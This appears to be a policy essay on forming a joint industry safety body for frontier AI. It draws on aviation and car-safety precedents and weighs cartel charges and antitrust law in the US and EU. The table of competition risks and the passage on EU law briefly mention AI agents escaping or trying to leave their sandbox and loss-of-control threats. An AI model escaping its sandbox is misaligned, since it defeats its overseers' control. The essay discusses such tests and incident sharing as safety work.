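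The founders also chose to avoid new regulations, which they considered slow and controversial. Terrain warning systems show a possible drawback of this choice. The FAA made them compulsory for airliners soon after CAST's first study. In 2020 Senator Dianne Feinstein was still asking the FAA to require them on all commercial helicopters, after the crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant and eight other people. She said they cost up to $35,000 per helicopter, which is a lot for someone who owns one old aircraft. Experts disagreed about whether the system would have prevented that crash. Hirschberg, whose society had favoured voluntary measures, concluded it might be time for more regulation.

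The gap between the airline and helicopter results does not measure the effect of having more operators, because helicopters differ from airliners in many other ways. They fly low, land in places without runways, and often have a single pilot, who may be under pressure to reach an injured person in bad weather. The results also aren't directly comparable, since the FAA's figure of 83 percent for airlines measures fatality risk, while the helicopter figures count all accidents.

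The differences among helicopter operators are more informative. Large and small operators received the same advice from the same team, and the smallest were the least likely to follow it. The theory predicts that small operators would be reluctant to pay for shared research, but it explains less well why one would skip a measure that protects its own helicopter. A better explanation may be that small operators lack the money, or the staff to read the recommendations.

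### Private aircraft

The General Aviation Joint Steering Committee applies CAST's method to private flying in the United States, where more than 200,000 aircraft belong mostly to individuals and small businesses. Its members include the FAA and associations of pilots and manufacturers. The committee aimed to cut the fatal accident rate by 10 percent between 2009 and 2018, to one per 100,000 flight hours, and the FAA reported that the rate had dropped below that target.

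The private-flying committee met its goal and the helicopter team missed its own only because the committee's target was an eighth as large. US helicopter safety improved by far more than the 10 percent the committee aimed for, so whether bodies met their own targets is a poor basis for comparing them.

Airlines and private operators differ more clearly in how much flight data they share. In 2016 the pooled system ASIAS received data from 45 airlines and 20 corporate and business operators, according to the FAA. The airline data covered nearly all US airline operations, while the committee was still trying to persuade private owners that sharing data would benefit them. Most small aircraft did not carry the recorders that airlines use. The FAA also has to estimate private flying hours from a survey, so the accident rate for private flying is less certain than the rate for airlines.

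A joint body cannot contact 200,000 private aircraft owners individually, but its regulator can sometimes make safer equipment cheaper for all of them. Private pilots have a strong reason to avoid crashing, since they are on board, but they may overestimate their own skill or be unable to afford better equipment. The committee found that loss of control was the leading cause of fatal accidents, and one remedy was a device that warns pilots when the wing is close to losing lift. In 2014 the FAA simplified its approval process for these devices, which made them cheaper to sell and install.

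### Cars

About 20 companies make nearly all new cars sold in the United States, so carmaking is closer to frontier AI in its number of firms than private flying is. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) brings carmakers together with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. MITRE, a non-profit that also runs ASIAS for the FAA, pools the data. Eight carmakers, which together sold more than half of new US cars, contributed to the first PARTS study in 2022.

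Each company told MITRE which safety features its individual cars had, and MITRE matched those cars with police crash reports. A single carmaker would have had fewer crashes to study and could not have shown whether its system was typical. The study estimated that automatic emergency braking with a driver warning had reduced crashes into the car ahead by 49 percent. A second study, published in January 2025, estimated the reduction from automatic braking at 46 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 percent for 2021 to 2023.

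People who buy cars with automatic braking may also be more careful drivers. The researchers adjusted for some differences between drivers but could not measure caution directly. Even so, PARTS has done more than most joint bodies to measure whether a remedy reduces harm. Carmakers were already fitting the brakes before PARTS published anything, so its figures measure the effect of the brakes, not the number of crashes PARTS itself has prevented.

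In a separate agreement with NHTSA and an insurers' research group in 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the US market promised to make automatic braking standard on nearly all their cars by September 2022. All 20 eventually kept the promise. It would be very hard to get a similar promise from 200,000 aircraft owners, or to check whether they had kept it.

The promise also shows the risk of letting a few firms choose their own standard. Consumer groups complained in 2016 that the standard was too weak. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a much stricter rule, which requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour. The carmakers' main trade group challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The companies may be right that the rule is impractical, but they preferred the standard they had negotiated themselves.

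### Few developers, many users and some outsiders

Even fewer companies build the most capable AI models than make cars. *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment*, by the European think tank cep, found OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others competing in a market that had looked as if it might end up with a single winner. By Olson's reasoning, this is a good number of firms for a safety body. Several developers are probably large enough to benefit from a shared study even if they paid for it alone, unless they fear helping a rival more than having an accident.

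Some of these rivals also own stakes in others. Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article by aicentral. Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each have a large stake in Anthropic. Two of the Standards Authority's three founders are therefore connected by ownership. If Google votes to excuse a weakness at Anthropic, outsiders will reasonably wonder whether Google is protecting its investment.

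Agreement among the leading American developers would leave out two important groups. The first is developers that publish open models. No authority can recall such a model once people have copied it, as TechCentral points out. A carmaker, by contrast, can at least write to the owners of a faulty car.

The second group is in China. TechCentral reported in July 2026 that DeepSeek and Zhipu AI were closing in on the most capable models. Demis Hassabis wants his proposed standards to apply to every such model, wherever it is made, but he has not explained how a US body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that broad access makes AI more secure than technical barriers do, and has released his company's latest model openly. But the blogger thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no bill can deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any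 model as long as it is open.

How much these gaps matter depends on the hazard. Suppose members of a safety body run 90 percent of the world's AI agents and adopt a fix that prevents half of their break-ins. If agents outside the body are equally risky, total break-ins fall by 45 percent. But a terrorist who wants a model's help to make a biological weapon needs only one capable model without safeguards, so 90 percent coverage may achieve very little against that hazard.

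If outside developers are nine months behind the members, an agreement among members to withhold a dangerous capability delays its spread by about nine months. A technical fix can remain useful for longer, because outsiders may copy it to protect themselves. An AI body should therefore publish its fixes wherever this wouldn't help attackers, even if it keeps the underlying incident reports confidential.

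### The cartel charge

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies coordinate to slow the development of their most powerful models. He wrote that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver from competition law for certain conversations about safety. The next day Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to Taha's *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*.

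Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few companies with similar commercial interests writing them under an antitrust waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He has his own commercial interest, since Cohere competes with these companies. In June he had presented G7 leaders with a choice between sovereign AI and "digital serfdom" (Gomez, 2026, *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice*). His criticism is therefore predictable, but a rule that keeps competitors out affects smaller companies first.

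Hassabis's original plan would have exempted start-ups and academic systems, which answers part of the charge. The exemption would not help a company like Cohere once its models became powerful enough to count as frontier models. By then, its larger rivals would already have written the tests.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), shares some of Gomez's suspicion. He said in September that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption seemed to want barriers against challengers. OpenAI said it did not need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited the airline industry as a precedent, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

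The airline precedent only partly supports him. CAST's members agree to voluntary changes in training, equipment and procedures, but not to fly less or delay buying new aircraft. The FAA is also a full member of CAST, whereas the three AI companies plan to start without government oversight.

### What US law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps.

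A safety motive does not by itself make an agreement between competitors legal. An engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). An AI developer could face the same objection if public safety were its only defence for an agreed delay.

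Antitrust law allows many less ambitious forms of cooperation. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signs of an attack and ways to stop it. The statement did not cover prices, output or strategic plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, suggests the statement as a model for sharing AI vulnerabilities and incident reports, but treats discussions of release dates and the pace of development as much riskier under antitrust law.

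Applied to a joint safety body, this distinction gives roughly the following picture:

| What members might do | Competition risk in the US |
|---|---|
| Share the technical details of an agent's escape | Low if they leave out business plans |
| Run safety tests together | Usually manageable if the tests need cooperation |
| Recommend a fix that each company may accept or reject | Probably low if the fix does not favour one company's product |
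| Set a standard that customers then demand | Higher if outsiders cannot meet it or help to write it |
| Agree to delay models or slow training | High |

Companies are less exposed to a charge of collusion under CAST's voluntary approach because they can reject a recommendation, though they can also ignore good advice. The hardest recommendations for an AI body would be those that amount to a delay, such as advising members not to release a type of agent until a new safeguard works. A public regulator could order the delay, which would be legally safer than asking competitors to agree on one. An official's presence at the competitors' meeting would not by itself make their agreement lawful.

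### Guidance, exemptions and a lawsuit

Companies lack up-to-date official advice on how far competitors may collaborate. The government withdrew its general guidelines on the subject in December 2024. It opened an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026, but had issued no replacement months later, according to aicentral. In September Stanley Woodward, who was leading the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer that had a specific concern. The department was also reportedly considering guidance on AI safety.

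A company can already ask the department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. This suits a joint safety body because its organisers could submit their actual rules on membership and information sharing. The letter would not bind courts or private plaintiffs. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can reduce the damages some joint ventures face, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes its protection as only partial.

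On 18 September paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow AI development and so made subscriptions less valuable. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs base much of their claim of an agreement on public replies to Amodei's essay on the day he published it. Public statements of support fall well short of an enforceable deal, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives away from safety meetings, even those unrelated to slowing development.

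Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy their models. This would cover most of what a joint safety body needs to learn from incidents, but it would not let companies agree to a slowdown. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that some companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow such an agreement.

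Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that reduced competition. Another argued that developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public, so the government should regulate them in advance. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, is more worried that fear of antitrust law deters companies from cooperation that would reduce catastrophic risks.

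The evidence so far favours guidance over an exemption. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began working together without a waiver, so the law evidently does not prevent all cooperation. A narrow law like the one Banks and Schiff propose might still be worthwhile, because guidance cannot stop a private lawsuit.

### What EU law allows

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it allows some that benefit consumers. In 2025, the European Commission issued an opinion on French wine producers who wanted to cooperate on greener methods, including using fewer pesticides. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*, the Commission accepted that such an agreement may be lawful if its benefits are real, it is necessary and proportionate, and it does not eliminate competition. Consumers must also receive a fair share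 of the benefits.

An AI safety body might meet these conditions by agreeing on a test of whether AI agents try to leave their sandbox. It would have more trouble meeting them if the test could run only on one founding company's cloud service. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts thinks companies may be able to discuss common safety standards as long as this does not make it harder for other firms to enter the market or grow. He sees more risk in coordination that limits output or protects established firms.

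*Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021), published long before Amodei's essay, examined 14 forms of cooperation among AI developers under EU law and suggested ways to reduce the legal risk where it found a conflict. The Commission's technology spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was up to companies to prove that their services were safe and that the Commission would not hold bilateral talks on a slowdown, according to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*.

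### Deployers ask for a voice

The AI counterparts of airlines are deployers, and there are far too many of them for each to have a seat on a safety body. In June 2025, eight technology companies, including Salesforce, Atlassian and Docusign, founded the AI Integrators Council to represent businesses that build AI into their own products (Axios, 2025). America's AI Deployer Council followed in November 2026, also seeking to give users of AI influence over the rules.

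In July 2026 Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, began contacting the heads of more than 40 companies about joining an enlarged Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, according to Retail Banker International. FStech's *JPMorgan chief ‘scouting CEOs for cross-sector AI group’* reports that he wanted companies from different industries to work together on AI risks and give their views to the Trump administration. This fits Olson's theory, because a small shop that uses a chatbot gains almost nothing by organising other users, while JPMorgan is big enough to benefit even if it does most of the work.

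Deployers would bring information that developers lack. A bank can see what an agent did inside its payment system and whether staff overrode it. The bank also has a reason to object if developers try to address every hazard by telling customers to be more careful. But the groups that represent deployers were set up largely to influence policy, and their largest members may want lenient rules that are cheap to comply with as much as developers do. A joint body should require deployers to contribute incident data in return for a seat.

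### What concentration helps and what it harms

The small number of frontier developers makes the early steps of CAST's method easier. A handful of companies could agree on common definitions, pool most of the data on the most capable models and pay for full-time analysts. A small staff could also track every member's progress on every recommendation, which it could not do for thousands of helicopter owners.

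Developers can also make some fixes for their customers. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can add a safeguard for all its deployers overnight. The body should therefore address recommendations to developers whenever they can solve the problem, rather than rely on each deployer to change a setting. Deployers will still have to do some things themselves, such as limiting which files an agent can open, and the body is likely to have the same difficulty with these as the helicopter team had. Making the safe setting the default would help, much as the FAA helped private pilots by making warning devices cheaper.

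Concentration does more harm when members have to judge one another. If three companies make up most of a committee, each knows that any firm it criticises will later review its failures in turn. CAST's members have opposing interests, since an airline gains nothing by excusing a fault in a Boeing aircraft. In AI, deployers, employees and a public agency could provide some of that opposition. They would need enough votes to stop developers from settling a recommendation among themselves. Smaller developers would also need a say in any standard that might later determine whether they can sell their models.
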